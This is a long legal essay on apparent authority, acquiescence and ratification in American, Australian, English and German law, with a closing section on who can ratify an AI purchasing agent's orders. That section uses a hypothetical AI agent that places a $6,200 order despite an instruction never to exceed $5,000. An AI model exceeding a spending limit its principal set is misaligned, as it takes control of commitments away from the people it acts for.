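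One part of the court's reasoning is weak. The Navy's invitation required an agent who signed a bid to supply evidence of his authority, and the court accepted, among other papers, an application in which Landauer had named himself as the authorized signer. By itself, that would have been only the agent's word, and the earlier bids came from Landauer too. The company itself contributed to the appearance of his authority by putting him in sole charge of its plant and leaving the Navy with nobody else to deal with. The first parts supplier has better evidence, because the manufacturer itself paid the six invoices.

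Silence during a single negotiation can also let a third party rely on the agent, as *Panamerican Operating, Inc. v. Maud Smith Estate* (Court of Civil Appeals of Texas, 2013) shows. PanAmerican, an oil and gas company, used an independent contractor named Robert Wormser to obtain leases and gave him a company email address, a telephone line and a cubicle. PanAmerican's president knew that Wormser was negotiating a lease with William Elder, the attorney for some mineral owners, but nobody told Elder that Wormser could not conclude one. The company denied Wormser's authority only after the price of oil fell sharply.

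The court upheld a finding that Wormser had apparent authority. It distinguished a Massachusetts case in which a swindler had little more than a company email address, because PanAmerican had sent Wormser to do this work. But some of the evidence the judges relied on, such as the cubicle, showed more about the company's relationship with Wormser than about what Elder believed. Elder had dealt with Wormser mainly by email. His best evidence was that Wormser had written to him from a company address for months as "we" and "our", and that the company had not corrected the impression.

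### Whether the principal has to know

International Paper of New York, the paper company in the Australian case, had argued that it knew too little for its silence to count as consent. It sold paper in Australia through a Sydney firm, Carmichael, Wilson & Co. A written agreement of 1901 required the firm to submit all contracts to New York for approval. In December 1903 the firm signed a contract in International Paper's name with James Spicer & Sons, who needed the paper to supply a newspaper company. International Paper did not perform. The trial judge excluded much of the Spicers' evidence and ended the case without letting the jury decide.

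The excluded evidence included three earlier deals that the Sydney firm had made in International Paper's name. One was a small order from the Spicers. The others were a three-year contract with a Brisbane newspaper company, made about six months before the Spicers' contract, and a twelve-month contract with the owners of the Melbourne *Argus*. The Spicers offered to prove that International Paper had supplied the paper and taken the money without separately approving either newspaper contract.

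International Paper's lawyers replied that a principal must know of the acts alleged to be holding out. They also argued that the earlier deals were not similar to the Spicers' contract, and that their client had performed them only after that contract was signed.

Chief Justice Griffith, with whom Justice Barton agreed, also thought the company's knowledge mattered, but he thought a jury could infer that knowledge from this evidence. If International Paper knew that its agents were acting as if their authority had no limit, the jury could disregard a secret limit. He answered the point about timing by explaining that a company's later conduct can show what it had known and allowed earlier. He was less definite about similarity. He thought the evidence could show that International Paper knew its agents were making "contracts of that sort", but he did not explain how alike the contracts had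 to be, and he remarked that the Brisbane contract might not prove much on its own.

The High Court of Australia ordered a new trial but did not find that the Sydney firm had authority. The newspaper contracts could help prove what International Paper knew, but they could not show what the Spicers believed unless the Spicers had heard of them. The Spicers' own small order was the only dealing that both sides certainly knew about.

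The requirement of knowledge is harder to justify when the principal has done something that the third party can see. Suppose nobody at the manufacturer reads the buyer's invoices, because its software pays any bill that matches an order. A buyer who knows this gains no actual authority, but the first supplier can't see how the manufacturer handles its bills. After six full payments, the supplier can reasonably assume that the manufacturer looks at what it pays for. The Restatement's test is whether the inaction looks like intentional acquiescence, so the supplier should be able to rely on these payments even though the manufacturer never noticed the excess.

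Texas law supports that result. The Court of Civil Appeals of Texas explained that apparent authority can arise when a principal knowingly lets an agent claim authority or is so careless that it gives the agent the outward signs of authority.

### Toleration and appearance in German law

German courts have developed separate doctrines for principals who know of the supposed agent's conduct and those who don't. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) defined both in *Vertragliche Haftung für unbefugte Nutzung eines eBay-Mitgliedskontos* (2011), a dispute over a misused eBay account. *Duldungsvollmacht*, or authority by toleration, exists when the principal knowingly lets someone act as its agent and the third party understands, and in good faith may understand, that this person has authority. *Anscheinsvollmacht*, or authority by appearance, applies when the principal does not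 know of the supposed agent's conduct but could have noticed and prevented it with proper care. The third party must also have been entitled to assume that the principal knew and approved. Normally the conduct on which the third party relies must have had a certain duration and frequency.

German courts also generally expect some duration and frequency before finding authority by toleration, according to a teaching note from Heidelberg University, *Ergänzungen zur Sitzung am 13.11.2019* (2019). The note suggests that in the few cases where courts have not insisted on this, the principal had probably given real authority by its conduct. Lawyers have long disagreed about how to classify toleration. Ahlering (2018), in *Bedeutung und Wandel des Arguments der Duldungsvollmacht seit der Entstehung des BGB*, traces a change from treating it as a tacit grant of authority to treating it as an appearance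 for which the principal must answer. In American terms, the first view resembles the series of acts in section 43, which can give the agent actual authority, while the second is closer to apparent authority.

*The Law of Agency in Comparison* (2013), an article on German and Louisiana law, considers whether authority by appearance goes too far. In Louisiana the principal must cause the third party's belief that the agent has authority, but in Germany it can be enough for the agent to cause it. The article concludes that the difference is probably small in practice, because a German principal is responsible only for conduct it should have noticed.

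### The bar on eBay

The eBay case began on March 3, 2008, when someone used a woman's password-protected account to offer the complete furnishings of a bar and bistro, with a starting price of one euro. The next day, a bidder offered up to €1,000. He was the highest bidder when the seller withdrew the listing a day later. He valued the furnishings at €33,820 and sued the account holder for that sum less his €1,000 bid.

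The bidder had no proof that she had posted the listing. The courts assumed that her fiancé had posted it without her knowledge while she was away. She had not given him her password, which he had found by chance. The Bundesgerichtshof applied the rules of agency by analogy because bidders would have thought they were dealing with her.

The court found no authority by toleration, because she did not know what he was doing. It also found no authority by appearance. She had no reason to expect him to use the account while she was away, and he had not used it before, so there was no earlier conduct for the bidder to rely on.

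The bidder argued that the account holder was responsible for the listing because she had not kept her password safe. Another panel of the same court had held an account holder responsible on that ground in an earlier case about trademarks, copyright and unfair competition. The judges refused to extend that rule to contracts. Under German law, the person who deals with an agent normally bears the risk that the agent lacks authority, and the principal's carelessness alone does not shift that risk to the principal. The bidder must also have had good reason to think that the account holder knew of the listing and approved it.

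The legal scholar Herresthal had argued for a stricter approach, because each eBay account belongs to one person who must keep the password secret. The judges thought internet security was too poor, both in 2008 and when they ruled, for anyone to be sure that the registered user was the one acting. They also rejected an argument based on eBay's terms, which made members liable for all activity on their accounts. Those terms were an agreement between eBay and each member. If they had made a member liable to every bidder, even for misuse she could not have prevented, they would have been unfair and invalid.

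The Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht in Bremen, a regional appeal court, applied the same reasoning in another eBay dispute. The buyer could only suspect that the account holder had been careless with his login details, and again there was no sign of repeated misuse.

Requiring misuse to be prolonged and frequent makes sense when the principal did not know about it. After a first misuse, the principal has had little chance to notice and outsiders have nothing to rely on. The manufacturer whose software paid six excessive invoices is in a much worse position than the woman with the eBay account, since it could have discovered the problem by reading the invoices.

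### Authority that lasts until the third party hears otherwise

People who deal with an agent do not know what the principal has told her privately, and the principal can be liable as a result, as in the English case *Summers v. Solomon* (1857). Solomon's manager regularly ordered stock for his jewelry shop from Summers, and Solomon paid for it. The manager then left his job, ordered more jewelry in Solomon's name and disappeared with it. Solomon had to pay because he had not told Summers that the manager no longer worked for him.

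The manager in that case had no authority left, but the same reasoning applies when a principal only restores a limit. Under section 3.11 of the third Restatement, the end of actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is authorized.

Barnes and Oldham's *The Legal Foundations of Apparent Authority* describes an 1812 case about sugar brokers in Liverpool who had bought and sold in their own names "in a multitude of instances". Lord Ellenborough refused to treat their principal's letters to them about prices and terms as limits on their power, since people who deal with an agent cannot know what his principal has told him in secret.

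According to *The Law of Agency in Comparison*, under the German Civil Code, if the principal told a third party directly that the agent had authority, the third party can rely on that authority until the principal tells them otherwise. If the principal announced the authority publicly, the principal must revoke it in the same way. The code also protects a third party to whom the agent shows a letter of authorization from the principal.

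The same idea gives a useful rule for appearances that arise from conduct. The principal should tell everyone who has seen the conduct it wants to stop, and should give public notice if the practice was public. It shouldn't leave this to the agent, who may have her own reasons for keeping quiet. A third party that learns of the limit some other way also loses its protection. (How to word the notice is a separate question.)

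### The seventh order, with each supplier

Suppose the manager pays the sixth invoice and sends her reminder only to the buyer. The next day the buyer orders another $6,300 of parts from the first supplier, which accepts. The manufacturer will probably have to pay. It can argue that the supplier knew the limit because the January letter was never withdrawn, but the supplier can answer that the manufacturer paid for six orders above the limit in four months and never mentioned it again. The manufacturer would then have to try to recover any loss from the buyer.

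Given the letter, the supplier's case would have been much weaker if there had been only one payment. An 1813 edition of the merchants' handbook *Lex Mercatoria*, quoted by Barnes and Oldham, contains a rule more favorable to third parties. If someone accepted bills of exchange for a man who was away, and the man approved on his return, he was bound if the same thing happened during his next absence. That rule is easier to defend where nobody has set an express limit. Even six payments would not let the supplier rely on a $19,000 order, because such an order is hardly "like business" in the sense of Bronson's case.

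If the buyer instead places the seventh order with the second supplier, she has no actual authority after the reminder. She has no apparent authority either, because that supplier has the January letter and no reason to think anything has changed. The order therefore binds nobody unless the manufacturer ratifies it. The result might have been different before the reminder, because she probably still had actual authority for an order of that size.

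The case would be closer if the buyer had shown the second supplier the six paid invoices. The payments were the manufacturer's own conduct, and the supplier would now know of them. But it would have learned of them from the buyer, whose authority was in doubt, and a careful supplier with the manufacturer's letter on file would probably have called the manager before accepting the order.

The manufacturer could have avoided the dispute with the first supplier by sending it a copy of the reminder. After receiving the copy, the supplier couldn't have relied on the six payments to support a new order over the limit.

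## Approving or rejecting one act without widening authority

A principal that has just discovered an agent's unauthorized act can usually approve or reject it without changing the agent's future authority. To do so, it must tell both the agent and the third party its decision before its conduct suggests a different one, and then act consistently with that decision.

Suppose the purchasing manager learns that the buyer has ordered $6,200 of parts from a supplier that knew about the $5,000 limit. The crates are unopened in the loading bay.

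### Find out what happened, then decide in time

The manager should first find out what she would be approving, including the price, the terms and anything the buyer told the supplier to get them. Otherwise she may become responsible for a false promise the buyer made, or her approval may not count because she didn't know the material facts.

She should also look for earlier orders over the limit. If this is the seventh, the buyer may have had authority to place it, in which case refusing it would be a breach of contract. Refusing it would also be a breach if the supplier could rely on apparent authority. In either case, the manager should write that the manufacturer will "honor" the order, without saying that she approves it, so that nobody mistakes her message for a decision to release the buyer from liability.

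The buyer may have made an honest mistake. DeMott warns against assuming that every agent who oversteps is a rogue, and adds that a principal's account of what it authorized may be unreliable. A manager who said "about $5,000" in January may sincerely remember in June saying "never more than $5,000".

If the manager has no power to approve the order, she should pass it to someone who has it. The case notes to the Georgia Code describe the chief executive of a housing authority who learned that the chief financial officer had diverted the proceeds of a sale in violation of federal rules. The chief executive did not object or tell the board. A court held that this silence ratified the violation and was cause for dismissal.

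Meanwhile the parts should stay in their crates, because using them could ratify the order. In another Georgia case, an agent traded in the principal's car for a new one without authority. The principal drove the new car intensively for almost six weeks without telling the seller of any wish to undo the exchange, and so had to pay for it. Georgia courts also presume ratification if an agent reports an unauthorized act and the principal does not repudiate it promptly or within a reasonable time. If the manager needs three days to decide, she should tell the supplier at once that the manufacturer has not accepted the order, is holding the parts, and will answer by Thursday. That keeps her silence from being taken as assent, though it would not excuse weeks of delay.

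The manager's answer should be a plain yes or no. A Georgia planter's overseer bought oats without authority, and the planter promised to pay the merchant if the overseer approved the bill. The court held that a conditional promise was not a ratification. If the manager writes that she will take the parts once the supplier lowers the price, she has not ratified the purchase either, and under the American rule the supplier can still withdraw.

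### Answer both the agent and the third party

Farmer (1996), in *Bells Banking Company vs. Jackson Centre, Inc*, wrote for the Tennessee Court of Appeals about a board that dealt firmly with its agent but left the third party guessing. Jackson Centre bought and renovated buildings in downtown Jackson, Tennessee. Its president, Robert Roark, showed the board a penciled draft of each lease, and the board approved each of the company's loans before he signed. Once he signed a lease without asking, and the board strongly disapproved.

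In October 1989 Roark signed a guaranty in Jackson Centre's name for up to $120,000 of another firm's debt to Bells Banking. The bank lent that firm about $80,000, the firm defaulted, and the bank sued Jackson Centre. The trial judge noted that Roark alone had signed several earlier loan documents and held the company liable. The appeal court reversed because the board had approved all of those loans in advance, and the single unapproved lease did not show that the board wanted Roark to act alone. The banker had also given Roark a blank resolution for the board to complete, then made the loan without getting it back.

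The directors handled the bank less well. Their secretary-treasurer had asked the bank about the guaranty in December 1989, and the directors took away Roark's authority in January. But when they met the bank in July 1990, they asked it to pursue the borrower first. The trial judge found that they gave the bank no reason to think the company would refuse to honor the guaranty.

Farmer held that the company had not ratified the guaranty, because it had not benefited from it. As DeMott explains, ratification does not require the principal to benefit, so a court following the Restatement might instead have asked whether the July request assumed that the guaranty was valid. A letter to the bank in January, saying that Roark had no authority and the company was not bound, would have removed the argument that it did.

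### Limit the approval and restate the rule

If the manager wants the parts, she should identify the order by number, date and price, and say she is approving only that order. Assent has to be specific, so a manager who says "whatever she ordered is fine" may fail to secure the parts and may also lead the buyer to think the limit no longer applies.

Any change to the limit belongs in a separate message with its own starting date. In 2014, a Georgia court distinguished authority for future acts from approval of a past one. An adult child had signed an arbitration agreement on behalf of a parent who had entered a nursing home, and the parent later gave the child a power of attorney. This did not ratify the earlier signature, because nothing showed that the parent knew about the agreement.

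The manager should then restate the limit, even if she thinks everyone remembers it. "Your limit is $5,000 per order, and only I can approve more" is clearer than "Please be more careful," which could mean that the buyer should negotiate harder. Restating the limit also prevents the buyer and the supplier from treating the payment as evidence that the limit has changed.

Her response to the next order over the limit will show whether she meant her objection. She should generally refuse the order if she can. If the production line needs the parts, she can approve the order with another written objection and require the buyer to get a second signature on every order for a while.

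### How later conduct defeats a reservation

A reservation is a statement that limits what others may conclude from an act, such as "we are paying this once, as an exception". It works only if the principal acts consistently with it.

If the manager writes, "We do not accept this order," but then releases the parts to the production line, her letter will probably not prevent ratification. A Georgia court wrote in 1933 that a principal ratifies an unauthorized act by knowingly keeping its benefit, "whether the principal intends thereby to ratify it or not".

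A reservation about future orders usually loses its force more slowly. Suppose the manager approves six large orders in a row, each with a note that the approval covers only that order. The buyer and supplier may confidently expect her to approve a seventh. But expecting approval is different from believing that the buyer no longer needs it, and all six notes made clear that the buyer still did. If the notes stop but the payments continue, the reservation gradually weakens, just as a reminder of the limit would.

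The notes can also become ineffective if the manager sends them automatically. If software adds "one-time exception" to every payment, including payments for orders within the limit, nobody can learn anything about a particular order from the phrase.

### The federal procedure

U.S. federal agencies handle unauthorized purchases through a formal procedure in section 1.602-3 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, *Ratification of unauthorized commitments*. The procedure applies to an agreement that is not binding solely because the government representative who made it lacked authority.

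Suppose an engineer at a federal laboratory, who has no power to buy anything, orders $6,200 of parts. The laboratory accepts and uses them. An official may ratify the purchase only if it meets seven conditions:

1. The government has accepted the goods or services, or has obtained or will obtain a benefit from performance of the agreement.
2. The official who ratifies has authority to make contracts.
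3. The contract would have been proper if an appropriate contracting officer had made it.
4. The contracting officer who reviews it finds the price fair and reasonable.
5. That officer recommends payment and a lawyer agrees, unless the agency's procedures expressly dispense with the lawyer.
6. Money is available now and was available when the engineer placed the order.
7. The ratification complies with any further limits in the agency's procedures.

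The third condition prevents an agency from approving afterwards a purchase it could not properly have made, and the sixth prevents it from approving one it had no money for at the time. The fourth could matter to this supplier if the same parts were on sale elsewhere for $5,300.

The head of the contracting activity, the part of an agency that does its buying, decides whether to ratify, unless the agency has designated someone higher. The head can delegate the decision, but no lower than the chief of the contracting office. The engineer's supervisor therefore can't approve the purchase, even if the parts were useful. Agencies must also try to prevent the need for ratification, and may not use the procedure "in a manner that encourages such commitments".

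A payment made this way gives the engineer no reason to think he may order more parts. Several officials had to review what he did, and none of them gave him authority to buy.

### The revised federal text

The government is rewriting these rules, and two versions of the procedure are in use. The codified version, section 1.602-3 in the edition effective March 13, 2026, has the seven conditions. The revised version, section 1.405 of *FAR Overhaul*, has six. Agencies can adopt the *FAR Overhaul* text as a departure from the codified rules, and DoD's *Class Deviation* has required Defense Department contracting officers to use it since February 1, 2026.

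The missing seventh condition concerned additional agency limits. The revised text also requires a lawyer's agreement in every case and no longer covers a benefit that the government has yet to receive. It omits the sentence about not encouraging unauthorized commitments. Agencies must still "take actions to avoid the need for ratifications", so the omission probably changes little in law. But the old sentence addressed the real danger that employees will treat a procedure that always ends in approval as permission to buy first and ask later.

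The revision is not final. A Federal Register notice (2026) lists Part 1, which contains the ratification procedure, among the parts a proposed rule covers. According to Wiley Rein's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), the government published its first proposals on June 23 and a second set on September 18, with more to come, and some of the changes go further than the text agencies already use. MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026) quotes a senior budget official saying on November 9 that the rewrite was "in the middle of being completed".

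Other parts of *FAR Overhaul* make it harder for anyone to infer authority from past payments. Contracting officers receive written certificates that state the limits on their authority. A contracting officer's representative, who helps monitor a contract, receives a letter that specifies the extent and duration of the representative's authority and warns of personal liability for unauthorized acts. The contractor gets a copy of the letter, so it cannot easily claim ignorance of the limits.

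The revised text also treats a single exception differently from a standing one. An agency head may authorize a departure from the rules for one contract action. A departure that affects several actions generally needs approval from the council that issues the rules, and an agency that wants a permanent change may propose a revision. A company could similarly let the purchasing manager approve one large order while allowing only the owner to raise the buyer's limit.

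The federal procedure does not prevent every informal ratification. LexBlog, a website for legal blogs, explains that federal ratification can be implicit or institutional, and that an express ratification may be valid even if the official skipped some of the required steps. A contractor without the right signatures may therefore still have a claim.

### Authority that has to be in writing

Some rules go further and prevent tolerance alone from creating authority. One is Rule 3260 of FINRA, the private organization that regulates American brokerage firms. It bars brokers from choosing investments for a customer at their own discretion unless the customer has first authorized a named individual in writing and the firm has accepted the account in writing. The firm must also promptly approve each discretionary order in writing and review these accounts frequently for excessive trading.

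Suppose a broker buys shares for a customer six times without asking, and she is delighted each time. A seventh purchase without asking still violates the rule, because her approval of the first six is not prior written authorization. Whether she can recover money lost on the seventh purchase is a separate question, and her approval of the earlier ones may count against her.

The rule has a narrow exception for price and timing. If a customer asks a broker to buy 200 shares of a particular company, the broker may choose when to buy and at what price without written authority, normally only until the end of that business day. The broker still can't choose the company or the number of shares.

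Many American states have a similar rule, called the "equal dignity" rule, for contracts that must be in writing, such as most sales of land. Under section 2309 of the California Civil Code, an agent needs written authority to make a contract that the law requires to be in writing. Section 2310 requires a ratification to take the same form that the original authorization would have needed. A Georgia court applied the same reasoning to seals, holding that a principal can ratify an unsealed contract without a sealed document.

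If the manufacturer's buyer signed a contract to purchase a warehouse, her manager's silence would therefore not be enough to bind the manufacturer in California, even if the manager had ignored similar contracts before. But a seller who had reasonably relied on the manufacturer's conduct might argue estoppel. Under section 3.02 of the third Restatement, a principal that encourages someone to rely on an agent's unwritten authority may be unable to use the lack of a written authorization as a defense.

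### What silence costs with forged checks

Bank customers can lose money by staying silent even when nobody thinks they authorized anything. Section 4-406 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that American states have adopted with some variations, requires customers to examine their statements with reasonable promptness and report unauthorized signatures they should have discovered. Under subsection (d), a customer who does not report a first forgery can lose claims for later ones by the same wrongdoer.

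Suppose the manufacturer's bookkeeper forges the manager's signature on a $900 check, which the bank pays on February 12. The bank makes the February statement available on March 3, but nobody reads it. The bookkeeper forges four more checks, some before and some after the manufacturer notifies the bank on May 5.

The manufacturer had a reasonable time, no more than 30 days, to examine the statement and report the first forgery. If a court allows the full 30 days, the period ends on April 2.

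| Bank pays the forged check | Amount | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| February 12 | $900 | The bank, unless it proves that the late report caused it a loss |
| March 20 | $1,100 | The bank, with the same exception |
| April 10 | $1,400 | The manufacturer |
| April 28 | $1,600 | The manufacturer |
| May 7 | $800 | The bank, which had notice by then |

The manufacturer loses $3,000 on the two April checks, provided the bank paid them in good faith. If the manufacturer had reported the first forgery by April 2, it could have recovered that money too. Thirty days is the maximum. If a court decided that ten days was long enough, the period would have ended on March 13, and the manufacturer would also bear the loss on the March 20 check, for a total of $4,100.

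If the manufacturer proves that the bank's failure to use ordinary care substantially contributed to the loss, the two share the loss according to their fault. But under subsection (f), a customer that does not report a forged signature within a year of receiving the statement loses its claim for that check, however careless the bank was.

This is stricter than the law on acquiescence, because the manufacturer never knew about the forgeries. It makes sense for forged checks because the customer can recognize its own signature and knows whom it meant to pay. The bookkeeper still has no authority to sign the manager's name, even for the checks the manufacturer ends up paying for.

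### When formality is worth the trouble

Formal procedures can be hard on people who did nothing seriously wrong. Under the federal procedure, a supplier that has delivered useful parts waits for a contracting officer, a lawyer and a senior official to act. It may then learn that the agency had no money for the purchase, and might have to pursue a claim another way. The engineer may have acted quickly to keep an experiment running, but until someone ratifies the order, he does not know whether he will have to answer for it.

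Delay also has drawbacks when nobody objects to the deal. DeMott points out that ratification can settle doubts about whether an agent had authority. It can also reassure outsiders who need the contract to be enforceable, such as a bank considering a loan to the supplier. According to the guiding principles in *FAR Overhaul*, trying to eliminate all risk would cost taxpayers too much.

Formality is easiest to justify when an act is large or hard to undo. A person selling land can wait for a signed authorization, and a broker can ask a customer to sign one before trading. Parts orders are smaller and more urgent, and a short email from the manager is almost as clear to the manufacturer. If the buyer regularly faces real emergencies, the manager would do better to set an explicit allowance, such as $6,500 when the production line would otherwise stop, than to keep forgiving her afterwards.

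### A reply to the buyer and the supplier

Suppose the manager has checked the facts, was free to refuse the order, and wants the parts. She could write to the supplier:

> We accept purchase order 1147, dated March 1, for $6,200, and will pay your invoice in full. Our buyer did not have authority to place this order, and our acceptance covers this order only. Her limit is still $5,000 per order, and a purchase split into smaller orders counts as one order. Please do not accept a larger order from her without my written approval.

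And to the buyer:

> I have approved purchase order 1147 for $6,200 because we need the parts this month. This does not change your limit, which is still $5,000 per order. Please ask me before placing any order above that. I have told the supplier the same thing. If you think I said something different about the limit, please tell me today.

If she rejects the order, she should tell the supplier that the manufacturer does not accept it and is holding the crates for collection. She can keep the sentences about the limit. Nobody should open the crates.

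## Who can ratify what an AI agent does

Suppose the manufacturer now leaves routine purchasing to an AI agent and instructs it never to spend more than $5,000 on an order. The software sends a supplier an order for $6,200 of parts in the manufacturer's name. The manager can accept or refuse the order afterward, as she could with the buyer's orders, but accepting it may not be ratification. Ratification is assent to what an agent did without authority, and the law does not generally count software as an agent.

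### Why software is not a legal agent

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the Restatement's definition of agency, which requires both the principal and the agent to be a "person". A computer program does not fit that definition because it is not a person and cannot consent to anything. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, credit DeMott with a related distinction between a tool, which adds to what a person can do, and a legal agent, which extends the principal's legal personality.

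In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer he could get a discount, but the airline refused to give him one. According to Desai and Riedl, the airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected the argument.

*Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) concludes that a bot is a mere tool of whoever deploys it, and that its activity would bind the deployer even if the law recognized it as an agent. The second claim is too broad, because even a human agent's order may bind nobody, as when the buyer ordered $6,200 of parts from a supplier that knew her limit. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), principals who want to escape liability typically argue that there was no agency relationship or that the agent exceeded its authority. Neither argument helps much if a court treats the software's order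 as if the manager had typed it, so the manufacturer may find it harder to escape an order placed by a tool than one placed by a disobedient employee.

### When the order already binds the user

American law on electronic transactions starts by treating automated programs as tools. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that can initiate an action or respond to one without a person's review. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every state except New York has adopted the act. The drafters explained that whoever employs such a tool is generally responsible for the results, because the tool "has no independent volition of its own". Machines that people program and use therefore bind the user even if nobody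 reviews the transaction.

In the drafters' example, a carmaker's computer orders goods from a supplier's computer, which confirms the order and processes the shipment. Both computers stay within parameters that people set beforehand, whereas the $6,200 order fell outside them. The drafters expected software to work only within its programming, but they foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day let it act "autonomously, and not just automatically". They left courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

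The Act does not determine whose order this is. Under section 9, which the Maine Legislature adopted, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters left it to other law to decide whether a record was a person's act.

Article 7 of the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, published by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025), lets the parties to a contract agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. Otherwise, the actions count as those of the person who uses the system for that purpose, and nobody can deny this solely because the outcome was unexpected. The model law binds nobody until a country enacts it.

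If the order is already the manufacturer's own act, the manager has nothing to ratify. Paying the invoice performs an existing contract, and refusing the parts breaches it. Desai and Riedl mention a company founder whose AI software quoted customers the wrong prices. He honored the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent more errors. If the quotes already bound him, he was keeping his promises by honoring them, though people might call it ratification.

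A user may also object to an act that broke none of her instructions. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight that meets all the traveler's specifications but leaves her one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. She could argue that a workable connection was an implicit condition. That would be a good argument against a human travel agent, who must interpret instructions reasonably. It is weaker against the airline, which received an ordinary booking from a tool she had chosen and set up.

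### When the software goes beyond its instructions

The case for attributing the order to the manufacturer is weaker if the manufacturer had told the supplier about the $5,000 limit. A court could still hold the manufacturer to the order because the manufacturer used the software. The court could instead apply the rules on ratification by analogy, or treat the order as a mistake.

Article 8 of UNCITRAL's model law, which countries may choose to adopt, softens attribution. The supplier may not rely on the order if the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the manufacturer did not expect it. The supplier's knowledge of the limit helps the manufacturer meet the second condition but not the first. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, cite several studies in which leading AI models missed users' instructions,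 especially in long or complicated tasks. A manufacturer that relies on a written instruction to enforce a spending limit can arguably expect an occasional $6,200 order, and article 8 would then not protect it. It would have a much better case if the order were for $620,000. The model law may therefore give a limit the supplier knew about less weight than agency law does.

Article 8 also stops only the supplier from relying on the order. It does not cancel the order, so a manufacturer that wanted the parts might still insist on delivery. That option would be much like the power to ratify, but without the rule that a principal must ratify before delay makes ratification unfair. A country that enacts article 8 would do well to add a time limit, since the article leaves further legal consequences to other law.

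Applying the rules on ratification by analogy would avoid both problems. The order would bind nobody at first, because the supplier knew the limit, and the manager could then accept it with knowledge of the material facts. A court would have to apply these rules even though the AI is not a legal agent. It should also apply the rules on apparent authority. Otherwise, the manufacturer could use a private instruction to escape any order it regretted, even against a supplier that did not know about the limit.

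Alternatively, the court could treat the manager's acceptance as a new agreement. Some of the language in Section 9 fits this reading, because the effect of a record attributed to a person depends on the circumstances at its "creation, execution or adoption". The choice affects dates. Suppose the software placed the order on March 1, the supplier promised delivery within thirty days of the order, and the manager accepted on March 12. Delivery is due by March 31 if she ratified the order, but the supplier could argue that it has until April 11 if she made a new agreement on the same terms.

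The law of mistake suits an order with an obvious error, such as a factory's order for 10,000 valves when it buys ten at a time. American courts are generally more willing to release a party from its own mistake when the other side had reason to know of it. The doctrine fits the $6,200 order poorly, because that order may be for the parts the factory needs at a normal price.

No decision from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied ratification to an AI agent's act. Until a court does, the most sensible approach is to apply ratification by analogy when the other party knew of the limit on the agent's authority, and to hold the user to the act when the other party did not. The doctrine of mistake would remain available for glaring errors. This approach would protect the supplier about as well as if a person had placed the order.

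### A chance to correct the error

Section 10 of the electronic transactions act gives people a limited right to undo their own errors. The West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error* grants this right to an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. Under the Massachusetts General Laws, the right applies only if the electronic agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The Maine Legislature's *Effect of change or error* also requires that she take reasonable steps to return what she received, or destroy it if told to, and that she not have benefited from it.

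Suppose the owner of a small workshop types 100 instead of 10 into a supplier's ordering bot, which immediately confirms the purchase. She can undo it if she promptly reports the error and meets the other conditions. If the bot had first shown her the quantity and asked her to confirm it, she would have lost this right by clicking "yes".

A user does not adopt a transaction merely by failing to correct an error she could have corrected, even though she resembles a principal that keeps goods it could have sent back. She may have clicked past the wrong number without noticing it, and so never decided to accept it. Section 10 doesn't treat her failure to correct the error as adoption either. Under the Maine text, if the special right does not apply, other law governs the error, including the law of mistake. The workshop owner may well lose under that law too, but on grounds other than ratification.

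The argument is even weaker for the manufacturer's own AI agent, because section 10 gives this right to individuals for errors they make themselves. Suppose the purchasing software lets the manager cancel any order within an hour. If she sees the $6,200 order and lets the hour pass, the supplier can fairly say that she accepted it. But her failure to cancel is very weak evidence of acceptance if the order went out at three in the morning while she was asleep.

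Another part of section 10 gives businesses more help. If the parties have agreed on a security procedure to detect errors and one of them skips it, the other may be able to undo an error that the procedure would have caught. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a verifiable chain of authority that would serve as such a procedure. For example, the supplier's system could check every order against a limit that the manufacturer had digitally signed. But an order over the limit may not count as an error "in a transmission" between the parties, so their contract should state that the supplier may not enforce an order that fails the check. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for companies that contract through automated systems (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026), but the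 European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

### What scholars take from agency law

Kolt analyzes AI agents using the common law of agency and the economics of delegation, but does not treat these as rules that already govern AI agents. He imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction does not specify which sites the agent may use or when it must ask for consent. Lawyers have long dealt with such gaps, but Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work as well on systems that are fast and hard to interpret. He groups the problems under information asymmetry, authority, loyalty and delegation. Ratification is not one of his headings, though his questions about consent are closely related to it.

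Desai and Riedl also use agency law only by analogy, but they are more optimistic about controlling software. They treat agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", and look to engineers for ways to satisfy it. An AI agent usually acts through interfaces that other programs control, so a payment interface can reject a $6,200 order, whereas a memo can only tell a human buyer not to place it. They also criticize Kolt for neglecting third parties. Their most relevant proposal for ratification is to provide explanations that help users understand when and how to reverse an AI agent's actions. A manager needs much the same information to decide whether to accept an action.

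Cheong and colleagues think the analogy fails earlier. One company may train the model, another host it and a third build the product around it, while the user supplies only the instructions. None of them alone fits the role of agent, and the user has no contract with most of them. Their analysis concerns agents' duties and who is responsible for breaches, not ratification, but it shows why it is hard to decide what the manager's approval covers.

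*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that a human agent who exceeds her authority incurs liability. Ratification usually releases her from it. Software has no such liability and no money to pay damages, so the manufacturer's only useful claim may be against the company whose faulty update caused the order. The manufacturer should not lose that claim by keeping the parts, because its manager accepted only the purchase and not the defective software. The manager would still be wise to state in writing that her acceptance is limited in this way.

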